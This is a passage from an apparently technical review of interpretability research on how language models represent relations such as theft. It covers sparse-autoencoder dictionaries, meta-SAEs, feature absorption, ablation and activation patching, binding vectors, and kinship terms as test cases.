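A theft is then (1, 1), and the four possible combinations are the corners of a square. The SAEs mostly learned these combinations. When both features always had equal strength, only one of five SAEs found even one true feature. Letting the strengths vary independently should have made it clearer that the features were separate, but the SAEs then found the combinations even more consistently.

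Changing the learning rate or the sparsity penalty did not reliably fix the problem. A penalty on similar directions did not help either, because the four corners are already as far apart as the four true features. When the researchers presented one feature alone in 75% of the inputs, more SAEs found the true features, but many still did not.

The example unusually favours merging features. Two pairs give four features and four combinations, so a dictionary of combinations needs no extra entries. With ten options in each set, there would be 20 features but 100 combinations. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to learn the true features in that case, but they ask what would happen if two particular features nearly always occurred together. The features for "taking" and "another's property" might be such a pair, since crime reports often mention them together.

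### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

If merging depends on how many entries are available, the size of the dictionary should affect whether theft gets its own latent. Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might learn a latent for each of the nine combinations, because "blue square" then needs only one active latent instead of two.

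To compare dictionaries, they developed *SAE stitching*, which inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. Suppose a hidden state contains one unit of some feature. If the smaller SAE lacks that feature, the new latent supplies the missing unit and the error falls. If the smaller SAE already has it, the reconstruction contains two units and the error rises. They call latents that reduce the error *novel latents* and those that duplicate existing ones *reconstruction latents*. Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of being added alongside them.

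Leask and colleagues used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Since they couldn't test every combination, they treated a latent in a larger SAE as novel if its direction was not close to any direction in the smaller one. In their second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel compared with the smallest. One of these novel latents responded to "make sure". On tokens where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the error of the SAE that contained the latent was 0.29 higher.

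Smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and the lack of a theft latent in one is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent theft. Other latents in the larger SAE were each close to several latents in the smaller one, which is consistent with the larger SAE having merged those latents.

The researchers examined this merging with a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the latent directions of another SAE instead of hidden states. They gave it the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE and a dictionary of only 2,304 *meta-latents*, so it had to look for directions that many latents share. It used an average of four meta-latents to rebuild each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein had these parts:

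- science and scientists
- famous people
- space and astronomy
- German
- electricity
- words starting with a capital E

To check the decompositions, GPT-4o mini was given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked to pick the latent from five descriptions. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent with its nearest ordinary latent, then retraining the encoder, made reconstruction only slightly worse.

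This is good evidence that an entry in a large dictionary can be split into parts. But the parts a meta-SAE finds differ from the parts of a definition. Someone could be a famous German scientist whose name starts with E without being Einstein. The parts for "rugby" included Ireland and words starting with R, and those for the Android operating system included Californian cities. A theft latent might likewise split into crime, police and words starting with "th". The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so much of what distinguishes them is unexplained.

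Even a split into "taking" and "another's property" would not prove that the model has a separate taking feature, just as a probe for taking can succeed without one. If stealing, borrowing and buying have indivisible directions with a cosine of 0.5 between any two, their average direction accounts for two thirds of the squared length of each. A meta-SAE could save dictionary entries by learning that average, and a labelling model would probably call it "taking".

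### Training an SAE to avoid composite latents

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, used the meta-SAE to change how the main SAE learns. The two train in alternation. The meta-SAE learns to rebuild the main SAE's latent directions, and the main SAE then pays a penalty for each direction dᵢ that the meta-SAE rebuilds well:

pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

Here d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction, and σ² controls how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. A perfect reconstruction gives a penalty of 1. With σ² = 1, a squared error of 1 reduces it to 0.37. The main SAE can reduce the penalty by moving its latents to directions that the meta-SAE hasn't learned to build from shared parts.

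Levinson tested the method on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents, and compared it with an ordinary SAE.

| Measure | Change with the best setting |
|---|---|
| Correlation between latents being active on the same tokens | 7.5% lower |
| Score for how well labels predict activations | 7.6% higher |
| Reconstruction error | 9.3% higher |

A test called fuzzing scores the labels. A language model reads a label and two passages, one real and one with the most strongly activating tokens replaced, and has to identify the real one. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 51.6% of the matched latents scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE.

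The drop in correlation may also be smaller than it looks. The ordinary SAE in the comparison had an average correlation of 0.00227, against about 0.0021 for the new one, but four other ordinary SAEs averaged about 0.00215. If these figures are comparable, the reduction relative to those four is only about 2%. The strongest penalty raised the correlation by 2.6–3.8%. On Gemma 2 9B, the same setting raised the fuzzing score by 8.6%, but those SAEs had not finished training and the correlation results were mixed.

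The examples raise doubts about whether this method would separate the parts of theft. The ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", while the new SAE had one for "too hot" and another for "me too". Similarly, "let" split into three latents, for suggestions, changes of topic and permission. Only one of these senses of a word applies at a time, whereas a theft involves both taking and another's property. The penalty might therefore separate stealing a bike from stealing a glance without splitting the bike theft into those two parts.

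Levinson acknowledges that a dictionary entry for Einstein may still be useful. The method is also limited as evidence about the model, because its training objective penalises latents that can be built from others. This penalty might remove a theft latent from the dictionary even if the model has a dedicated feature for theft.

### Testing hierarchies of latents

In *feature absorption*, a general latent stays off when a more specific one is active, even though both apply. For example, a dictionary could contain a latent for taking and another for theft, which is a kind of taking. If the theft latent's direction already includes taking, activating the taking latent as well would increase the sparsity penalty and count taking twice, so the taking latent stays off.

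Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested for concept hierarchies in six kinds of SAE, most of which were designed to encourage them. They used image data and took hidden states from two vision models and the image-processing part of a Gemma model. For most SAEs, they built a hierarchy by checking which latents were usually active when another was. They then tested, among other things, whether the supposedly specific latents were more specific than the general ones, and whether the general latents responded at least as strongly as the specific ones.

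The hierarchies often made sense but were mostly shallow. An ordinary SAE produced one with about 2,120 latents, only 80 of them at the third level or deeper. Only the kind of SAE that learned to reconstruct each image at several levels of sparsity had substantial structure at the deeper levels. It grouped chickens under birds, and hens, roosters and eggs under chickens. It also put swimming pools and billiards under one latent for "pool", presumably because the vision model had learned from captions.

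Absorption was common, and it could also be gradual. When a general latent and a specific one were both active, the general latent was often weaker when the specific one was stronger. An SAE design with a built-in hierarchy made the two levels activate together more reliably, but its lower-level latents were generally no more specific than those above them.

The results may not carry over to text, and "hen" is a kind of object, whereas theft depends on several participants. Still, if the taking latent does not activate on thefts, the hidden state may nevertheless contain taking, because the theft latent may have absorbed it. A researcher could check by applying a separately trained probe for taking to the same hidden states.

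### Do the same latents stay active?

If a composite is additive, it should also activate the latents for each of its parts. A theft, for example, should activate both the latents for taking and those for another's property. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this kind of prediction on easier cases, such as "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add latents without removing those for "shovel".

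The test works in an artificial setting. The researchers generated hidden states from 70 known features and compared the latents for a pair of features with the combined latents for each feature alone. In sufficiently wide SAEs, the two sets largely matched.

It mostly failed in language models. The researchers took 200 nouns, put up to five compatible adjectives in front of each, and recorded the latents active on the noun. The added adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of the latents that the bare noun had activated, and more adjectives switched off more latents. The pattern was similar across models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

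Absorption is one possible cause of the lost latents, since a latent for yellow tools could replace one for tools. But SAEs designed to reduce absorption lost latents at broadly similar rates. Bolik and colleagues also argue that interference between nearby directions can't explain all the losses. In the middle layers of their smallest model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in its processing. Many of those had fallen to near zero on the noun, with no sign of strong suppression. The model might have already used the information and stopped representing it, in which case a single layer gives an incomplete list of the parts.

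Shared latents also don't reliably match human judgements of similarity. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but the overlap between a word's latents and its category's latents was almost unrelated to such ratings. So the overlap with "theft" probably wouldn't show that shoplifting is a more typical theft than keeping a lost wallet.

If adding "yellow" can turn off half the latents for "shovel", then the fact that half the latents for taking turn off in a passage about theft is not evidence that the model represents theft as a single unit. For comparison, the researcher needs to know how many of the latents for taking turn off when someone takes a red bike. An SAE that always keeps the same number of latents active would also be unsuitable for this test, because each latent that turns on forces another off.

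### What an SAE could contribute on theft

Stitching could provide a more direct test than labels. It would insert a theft latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one that has latents for taking and for another's property but none for theft. If the model stores theft as the sum of those parts, the smaller SAE can already rebuild the hidden state, and the new latent should increase the error. If the state also contains a separate theft direction of length 1, the smaller SAE misses it, and the new latent could reduce the squared error by up to 1. This test would measure the interaction term with a learned dictionary instead of a table of averages.

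As with probes and interaction terms, the passages should avoid words such as "steal", and the test needs a control, such as adding a latent for "red bike taken". The table compares this test with other possible findings.

| Finding | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Taking and another's-property latents are active on thefts in varied wordings, and a theft latent doesn't reduce the error | Theft is a sum of parts |
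| A theft latent reduces the error much more than the control does | A dedicated feature, which the model may compute from parts |
| The theft latent responds to "steal" and "thief" but not to thefts described without such words | A unit learned from wording, or a detector for the words |
| The theft latent appears only in large dictionaries, where its direction is close to a sum of taking and another's property | Dictionary size |
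| A meta-SAE splits the theft latent into taking and another's property | Shared structure, but not necessarily features that the model uses |

A theft latent would be better evidence that theft is a unit in a small dictionary than in a large one. An SAE with only 768 entries has little room for combinations, so the latent would be harder to explain as a by-product of spare capacity. It could still be a merger of separate features if crime reports made up much of the training text. Repeating the test on text where takings, loans and recoveries are as common as thefts would help rule that out.

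The latents would also have to record whose bike it was, and the SAEs trained on the small lookup transformer often missed such links. To find out whether a model uses any of these latents, researchers have to change them, individually or in groups that tend to be active together.

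## What happens when relation features are removed, added or swapped

Probes and SAEs don't show whether a model uses the information they detect. Researchers can test this by changing the hidden state while the model processes a passage. Most such experiments use ablation, amplification or activation patching.

*Ablation* removes a feature. If v is a unit vector for "another's property", the researcher replaces the hidden state x with

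x − (x·v)v

which has no component along v. With an SAE, she sets the latent's activation to zero. If the model then treats thefts as ordinary takings, it needed that component to recognise them.

*Amplification*, also called steering, replaces x with x + αv, where α sets the strength. If the model then describes a theft in response to a passage about a loan, adding v was enough to produce that answer, given the rest of the passage.

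*Activation patching* replaces a hidden state with the one from the matching token of another passage. Zhang and McCoy gave models a sentence saying that an actor will see the student, then had them complete a sentence saying that the student will be seen by someone. They replaced one hidden state at a time with its counterpart from a passage about a linguist. The models answered "linguist" when the patch was at the word for the person who sees in early layers, or at the last token of the prompt in late layers. A probe might find the linguist at both tokens in the same layer, but only patching shows which token the answer depends on.

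A patch replaces the whole state, so a change in the output doesn't show which information caused it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) notes this limitation in its own patches.

Interventions can test whether a model separates a relation from its participants, or whether it splits the relation into parts. Swapping the whole relation "capital of" for "currency of" tests only the first. To test for parts, a researcher has to change one proposed part of a relation and leave the others unchanged.

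### Exchanging countries and relations

Deng, Hu and colleagues, in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, intervened on groups of SAE latents. They used Gemma 2 2B with an SAE of 16,384 latents at every layer, and found the groups from a handful of prompts:

1. Run a prompt such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three examples about other countries, and keep every latent that is among the five most active on any token.
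2. Link two latents in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Discard latents that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text.
4. Switch off each remaining group of linked latents and measure how much the probabilities for the next token change.

Usually only two or three groups per prompt had a large effect. The researchers formed the group for China from the latents that recurred in prompts about its capital, currency and language. They chose some of the groups by hand, partly because the automatic labels were unreliable. For example, none of the groups from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain.

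The next table gives the model's most likely answers when asked for a capital.

| Country | No change | Country group removed | Capital group removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Beijing 97% | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10%, Rome 10% | "the" 12%, China 7%, Beijing 6% |
| Nigeria | Abuja 85%, Lagos 11% | "New" 8%, Islamabad 7%, Kathmandu 7% | Lagos 17%, "the" 12%, Nigeria 7% |

Without the China group, the model still named capitals, but of other countries. Without the capital group, it produced words connected with China.

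The researchers then switched off one group and raised the activations of another, in differently worded prompts that contained no examples. When they replaced the China group with the Nigeria group in a question about China's capital, the model answered "Abuja" with a probability of 87%. When they also replaced the capital group with the language group, it answered "English" with a probability of 75%.

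| Task | Change the country or word | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translations of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changes to 8 verbs, such as past tense | 48% | 23% | 19% |

These success rates are somewhat generous, because the researchers chose the strength that worked best on the same prompts they used to measure success, and they usually counted an answer of up to five tokens as correct if it contained the right word. When they changed a question about China's language into one about Nigeria's capital, "Lagos" was the most likely next token, but the full answer named both Lagos and Abuja. Still, compound answers appeared so often that the two groups must combine in a fairly regular way. The results for countries were similar in Gemma 2 9B.

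The groups also worked better than single latents. Using only the most influential latent from each group reduced the success rates for countries to 83%, 83% and 75%. Removing groups from the country task left the model's accuracy at 100% on other country facts and 93% on translation, so the edits did not impair the model across the board.

The relation groups were mostly in later layers than the country groups, with exceptions. China's group extends through nearly every layer, while Nigeria's is mostly in the early and middle ones. Within the groups for capital, currency and language, latents in later layers had more effect on the model's answer, but for translation languages, latents in earlier layers had more effect.

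The swaps show that the model uses the relation separately from its participants, but not whether "capital of" has parts, because the researchers always swapped its whole group of latents at once. The number of latents in a group is not evidence of parts either, because a feature that persists across layers would produce a chain of highly correlated latents that all represent the same thing.

For theft, the grouping would depend on which tokens activate each latent. If the latents for taking were active on "took" and the latents for someone else's property were active on "Bob's", the method would put them in different groups, and a researcher could remove them separately. If both were active only on "stole", the method would probably put them in the same group. Removing half of that group at a time would then be a better test than removing all of it at once.

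The Nigerian answers may hint that the capital relation is made of parts. Removing the capital group made Lagos, the country's largest city, the model's top answer, as though the removal took away "seat of government" and left "city in Nigeria". But Lagos was already the runner-up, so the removal could also have just weakened the right answer.

### Antonyms as an operation

The method had a 0% success rate when Deng and colleagues used it to turn another question about a verb into a request for the verb's synonym, antonym or past tense. They suggest that these relations may depend more on attention heads than on the sparse latents they grouped.

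*antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* examined the matrices that attention heads in 13 models apply to the information they copy. In the heads that were best at producing antonyms, the largest eigenvalues of these matrices were nearly always negative, with almost no imaginary part. Such a matrix reverses vectors that lie along the corresponding eigenvectors, turning (1, 0) into (−1, 0), for example. A head like this could turn "hot" towards "cold" without any vector that means "antonym of", so a researcher who searches hidden states for such a vector could miss the relation.

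Antonymy does seem to be replaceable in a larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the mechanisms behind various abilities of this model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to a review of the paper, they could swap the operation (antonym or synonym), the word it applies to ("small" or "hot") or the language, and all three kinds of swap worked well. Replacing "small" with "hot" should change the answer from "large" to "cold", and replacing antonym with synonym should instead give something like "little".

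Language seems to be separable in other models too. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that intervening on a few language features in the final layers changed the output language.

The antonym circuit is also evidence of separation rather than splitting. One could define an antonym as a word at the opposite end of the same scale, and a synonym as a word at the same end. If the model built both relations from these parts, changing only the end should turn one relation into the other. Swapping the whole operation doesn't show whether the model uses these parts or has two unrelated operations.

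Recognising theft could also require an operation, even though theft isn't a function from one word to another. If attention heads compare the owner with the taker, the hidden states might contain only the inputs and result of that comparison. Researchers would then have to intervene on latents in the layers before and after the comparison, and on the heads to find the comparison itself.

### Relations that survive removal

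Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, combined probes with SAE interventions to study four relations between words: synonymy, antonymy, *hypernymy* (from a specific word to a more general one, such as "dog" to "animal") and *hyponymy* (from a general word to a more specific one, such as "dog" to "beagle").

The dataset contained 1,000 word pairs for each relation from WordNet, a dictionary of such relations, and 1,000 unrelated pairs. Each pair appeared in three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together". The probe chose among the five classes using the average of all the tokens' hidden states. The training and test sets shared no words, which guards against memorising.

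In every model, antonymy was the easiest relation to decode and synonymy the hardest. At the best layers, accuracy for antonymy was 68% in Pythia-70M, 73% in GPT-2 and 98% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 49%, 54% and 74% for synonymy. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, without a sharp peak.

The researchers also reversed the word order within the hypernym and hyponym pairs and swapped the two labels. If the probe detects the direction of the relation, its accuracy should not change. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 percentage points on the hypernym pairs, but by 24 to 29 on the hyponym pairs. The probe may have relied partly on which words typically appeared in each set.

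For Llama, the interventions used the 256 SAE latents with the highest probe weights, less than 1% of the dictionary. They either removed these latents from pairs that had the relation or added them to unrelated pairs. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Relation | Rise in unrelated pairs given this label after adding latents | Pairs that lost the correct label after removing them | Change in the probe's margin after removal |
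|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 79 points | 62% | −0.49 |
| Hyponymy | 75 points | 41% | −0.94 |
| Hypernymy | 69 points | 35% | −0.18 |
| Synonymy | 66 points | 24% | −0.35 |

The margin is the probe's score for the correct relation minus its highest score for another relation, on a standardised scale. Random sets of latents had less than a tenth of the effect. The effects were much weaker in the two smaller models, and adding latents in GPT-2 raised the share of pairs with the target label by at most 9 percentage points.

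Diera and Scherp conclude that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly, in many latents, whereas hyponymy depends on a compact set. The evidence is mostly the difference in margins, since the shares of pairs that lost their labels, 35% and 41%, are close. The probe also recognised fewer hypernym pairs before any latents were removed, which limits how many could lose their labels. Redundancy would explain the small change in margin for hypernymy, but the experiment did not test it separately, for example by removing more latents until the relation disappeared.

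The larger problem is that Diera and Scherp measured the effects on the probe, not on the model's output, as they acknowledge. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the latents, so changing the ones with the largest weights is bound to change the score. The experiment shows that a small share of the latents carries much of the information the probe uses, but the model might not use any of them when it generates text about dogs and animals.

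Even if hypernymy resists removal, it could still have parts. Suppose a model reports a theft whenever the total theft signal is above 1.5, and has three copies of the signal, each of strength 1. Removing one copy leaves 2, so the answer doesn't change. This is true whether each copy is an indivisible theft vector or the sum of a vector for taking and a vector for another's property. The *echo features* from the section on binding are one way such copies could arise.

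If a model still represents a relation after a researcher removes its feature, the model might be building that relation from simpler features. For example, a model that computes theft from taking and ownership could compute it again in a later layer after the researcher deletes it. To rule this out, the researcher would have to remove the theft direction at every later layer too, and train a new probe on the edited states to check that no information about theft remains.

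A successful removal also doesn't show that a relation is indivisible, since deleting an essential part would make the whole relation disappear too. The output that replaces the relation is more informative. If the model describes an ordinary taking, as in the first section's predictions, that would suggest that one part is gone and another remains. If it produces gibberish, we would learn very little about parts.

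### Swapping who has what

The section on binding described how two tokens could share an identifier that marks them as belonging together. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found causal evidence for such a mechanism in pretrained models. In their main task, the model read a short passage saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then had to name the city where one of them lives.

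Replacing the hidden states for "France" at every layer of LLaMA 30B with those for a country from another passage made the model place Alice in the new country's capital instead of Paris, while Bob stayed in Bangkok. The hidden states for the country must therefore also contain something that connects it to Alice. Moving the states to different positions in the sequence made little difference, so the connection does not depend only on which words are nearby.

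They proposed that the model adds a *binding vector* to each word's own vector:

state(France, pair 1) = f(France) + b(1)

state(Thailand, pair 2) = f(Thailand) + b(2)

The people also have binding vectors. To answer a question about Alice, the model selects the country whose binding vector is paired with hers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference b(2) − b(1) by averaging over 500 passages. They then added it to the first country's state and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap which person each country is bound to without changing the countries themselves.

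| Edit | Original answer for the first person | Original answer for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' binding vectors | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's binding vectors | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length to the countries | 98% | 100% |

Swapping either set alone reversed the model's answers, but swapping both left them unchanged. This is hard to explain as general damage to the hidden states, because two edits would then do more harm than one.

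Binding vectors can take a range of values. When the researchers moved one pair's vectors to various points in a plane, the model still answered correctly as long as they were far enough from the other pair's, but it guessed when they were close. The vectors also transferred between tasks. With three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, binding vectors from a task about coloured shapes restored accuracy on the capitals task to 71%, compared with 88% for vectors from the capitals task itself and 31% for random ones. However, the model used a different mechanism for one question-answering task, and the swaps worked better in larger models.

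These vectors are easier to find than the identifiers described in the section on binding, whose values could change from one passage to the next. Averaging over hundreds of passages would not have found them if the first pair had received a new vector each time.

A swap like this could test whether a model uses ownership to recognise theft. In a passage where Ann owns a bike, Bob owns an umbrella, and Ann takes the bike, exchanging the owners' binding vectors should make the model treat the bike as Bob's. If the model then outputs that Ann took someone else's property, that output depends on the binding. Feng and Steinhardt held the activations of later tokens fixed when they made their swaps. In the theft test, the researcher would have to let the model recompute those activations, because it might compare the taker with the owner at the word "takes".

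### Longer lists and several kinds of link

Later work found that models use more than one method. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), earlier studies mostly found a positional mechanism, in which the model works out where the answer is, such as in the second clause, and retrieves it from there. Feng and Steinhardt's binding vectors could carry the same kind of information, since they distinguish the first pair from the second. But the evidence for the positional mechanism was strongest for passages with only two or three pairs.

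Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of passages for which different mechanisms would produce different answers. In the original passage, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source passage, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers patched the last token's hidden state from the source into the original, just before the model would have retrieved its answer.

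| What the patched state contains | Answer to the original question |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| None of these | tea |

When Gemma 2 2B was given a list of 20 pairs, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle, where the model relied more on the name or the pointer. A formula combining position, name and pointer predicted the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every answer as equally likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

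A token's state can't depend on later words, so in "Bob owns the bike", the state for "Bob" contains nothing about the bike. The model therefore needs the pointer to identify Bob as the owner when it answers "Who owns the bike?"

To check that the pointer wasn't the answer itself, the researchers used a source passage whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the original passage. Patching at the same layer no longer made the model give the source's answer. Patching one layer later did, because by then the state contained the answer.

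Swapping only the position-based vectors in a long story about belongings might therefore change the output little, even if the model accurately represents who owns what. The mixture of positional and name-based links also changes with length. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted more filler between the pairs, the name-based link weakened and the positional link became less precise.

### Taking things out of boxes

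Recent papers don't appear to include any intervention on features for giving, selling or stealing. The closest result in Deng and colleagues' paper is for "possess", the only verb of possession they tested. Steering the model from another verb to "possess" worked in 6% of cases, but steering to "sink" worked in only 20%, so the failure may have little to do with possession. They conclude that their method didn't find stable groups for these verbs.

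*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) comes closer to a transfer, using stories in which objects are put into boxes and taken out again. The paper trained probes to detect a "remove tag" at the tokens for the object and the box, then erased what each probe detected. Only erasing the tag at the object's token affected the model's answers in the intended way, so the model apparently didn't use the information at the box's token, even though a probe could read it.

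The paper also concludes that the tag marks the object as removed in general, not as removed from a particular box. If models treat possession similarly, the token for a stolen bike might record that someone took it but not from whom. That would be enough to answer whether the bike is still in the garage, but not to identify the victim. The result concerns location, though, so it at most suggests how a model might track possession.

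Consent would suit activation patching, because a single word can change it. In two otherwise identical passages, Ann asks Bob for his bike and takes it after he says "no" in the first or "yes" in the second. A researcher could patch the state for "no" into the second passage and check whether the model now describes a theft. Repeating the patch at later words and layers could show where the refusal combines with the taking. Control passages in which Bob answers an unrelated question would show whether the model responds to the refusal or just to the word "no".

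### Edits that push the model off its normal range

An intervention can create a hidden state that no text would produce. The model's response may then reflect how it behaves in an abnormal state rather than how it normally processes a relation. How well Deng and colleagues' edits worked on country facts depended heavily on the strength of the edits. In the table, a strength of 1 raises each latent by the highest activation the researchers had observed.

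| Strength | Successful changes of country | Successful changes of relation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87% | 17% |
| 0.10 | 96% | 60% |
| 0.20 | 54% | 67% |
| 0.40 | 15% | 93% |
| 1.00 | 18% | 63% |

Even a strength of 0.2 was too high for countries, perhaps because the edit raises many latents in many layers at once. Some strong edits to verb relations produced nonsense. When the researchers amplified the past-tense group in a request to capitalise "include", for example, one of the most likely tokens was "AddTagHelper", a term from web programming. The 0% success rate for past tense is therefore weak evidence that the model has no feature for it.

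At each layer, the researchers replaced the model's hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction, so the edited model also lost whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct. The fair comparison is therefore with a model that runs on unedited reconstructions.

Patching partly avoids impossible states, because each patched state comes from a real passage. But the state can still conflict with its new context. For example, the state for "stole" from a story about Ann might contain information about her that contradicts a story about Cal.

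One control is to replace a state with random noise of the same length. *Copying Before Suppression* did this at a repeated name in the prompt, using a model at different stages of training. At an early stage, when the model tended to prefer the wrong answer, patching in a state from another prompt reversed that preference. Noise also shifted the preference towards the right answer, although it contains no information about any prompt. An edit can therefore push a model towards the expected answer merely by disrupting something. If removing a supposed ownership feature makes a model stop calling events thefts, the researcher should check whether removing a random direction has the same effect.

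She should also count an edit as a success only if the answer changes to the one she predicted. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that transplanting the states for a stretch of reasoning changed the agent's action in 25.0% of cases, but produced the intended action in 20.8%. If she edits consent in the theft example, a change to "Ann borrowed the bike" would count as a success, but a switch to another topic would not.

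### Edits that work through unused pathways

Replacing only part of a hidden state is more precise than replacing all of it, but it can mislead even when the output changes as predicted. Suppose that one coordinate of the state is 1 for thefts and 0 for loans, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use a second coordinate, and a high value there would make the model output "theft", but it is 0 in both kinds of passage. The state is then (1, 0) for a theft and (0, 0) for a loan.

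Suppose a researcher looks for a direction that turns loans into thefts and finds the one halfway between the two coordinate axes. The theft has a component of about 0.71 along this direction, and the loan has none. Giving the loan the theft's component changes it from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The second coordinate is now 0.5, a value it never has in real passages of either kind, so the model reports a theft. The direction distinguishes thefts from loans, and changing the component along it changes the answer, but the model doesn't normally use it to tell them apart.

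Replacing the whole state would reveal the problem in this example. The loan's state would become (1, 0), with the second coordinate still at 0, and the model's answer would still be a loan. An edit to part of a state is therefore suspicious if it has more effect than replacing the whole state. The researcher can also test the two coordinates separately and check whether the one that affects the answer ever varies in ordinary text.

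Comparisons with random subspaces are useful but don't solve this problem. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) measures how well a subspace found with one type of passage works on another, on a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace of the same size and 1 is the effect within the original type. This rules out the possibility that the effect comes from disrupting the model in a way any subspace of that size would. However, a random subspace is unlikely to hit a pathway the model doesn't normally use, whereas a search for subspaces that change the answer could find one because it has that effect.

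Feng and Steinhardt's swaps are less vulnerable because they calculated the binding vectors from averages of ordinary hidden states, without searching for directions that change the answer. A researcher studying theft could likewise average the hidden states for taking another's property and, separately, for taking one's own, use the difference as the direction for ownership, and only then test whether removing it changes the model's answers about theft.

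## Kinship terms as a test with known definitions

A researcher who wants to remove one part of theft must first decide what its parts are, and lawyers and linguists disagree about that. Kinship terms are easier. Few English speakers would dispute that an aunt is a sister of a parent, so a researcher can invent a family, work out from the definition who is whose aunt, and compare the result with a model's answers. The prompt describes the whole family, so these tests don't depend on stored facts about real people, unlike the test in which linear maps rarely recovered the name of a person's father.

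### Chains and bundles

One way to define a kinship term is as a chain of more basic relations:

aunt(x, z) ≡ sister(x, y) ∧ parent(y, z), for some person y

*Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (2025) uses a benchmark that derives relations such as aunt and paternal great-aunt from four basic ones (mother, father, son and daughter). In these terms, someone's aunts are the daughters of their grandparents, except their own mother. This exception resembles the condition that a thief and an owner must be different people, so even "aunt" can require a model to check whether two descriptions refer to the same person.

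The other way is to list properties.

| Term | Sex | Generation | In the direct line of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Female | +1 | Yes |
| Father | Male | +1 | Yes |
| Aunt | Female | +1 | No |
| Uncle | Male | +1 | No |
| Niece | Female | −1 | No |
| Nephew | Male | −1 | No |

If a model represents these terms as additive composites of the three properties, then

v(aunt) − v(uncle) = v(mother) − v(father) = v(niece) − v(nephew)

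because everything except sex cancels out. Adding the same difference to "uncle", "father" or "nephew" should then turn each into its female counterpart. A probe for sex that has seen only parents should also work on aunts.

A chain makes a different prediction because the order of its links matters. A parent's sister is an aunt, but a sister's parent is normally one's own parent. The sum v(parent) + v(sister) is the same for both, so a model that stores "aunt" as a chain needs some way to record the order. A bundle avoids this problem but can be too coarse. A mother's female cousin has the same three properties as an aunt, so the bundle would need a fourth to distinguish them. A model could also use both, by following a chain to find out that someone is an aunt and then storing the result as a bundle.

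In neural networks, the second idea goes back to Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), which contrasted two theories of concepts. On the structuralist theory, a concept's relations to other concepts define it, so a network can give each concept one unit and store the relations in the connections. On the componential theory, a concept is a set of features, and each feature has a unit. Hinton objected that componential theories explained little about structures in which several concepts play different roles. His own networks used units that combine a feature with a role, such as a unit that is active only if the agent is male. These units are an early form of bound composite.

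Hinton illustrated the approach with two family trees of the same shape, one with English names and one with Italian names. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to output everyone who stood in that relationship to the person. Each person had a separate input unit, so no two people were more alike in the input than any other two. The network had to develop its own features by back-propagation, a method of adjusting connections. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) introduced this method in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Hinton reports that the network's patterns made explicit the features that were only implicit in the facts.

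Such features support what he calls micro-inferences. If the first person is old and the relationship is "husband", which joins people of the same age in his trees, then the answer is old too. One such rule covers many couples. The features needed for the task may still differ from those in a dictionary. For example, Colin and his sister Charlotte have the same mother, so Colin's sex doesn't help identify their mother, and there is little reason for the network to represent it when he is the person in the question.

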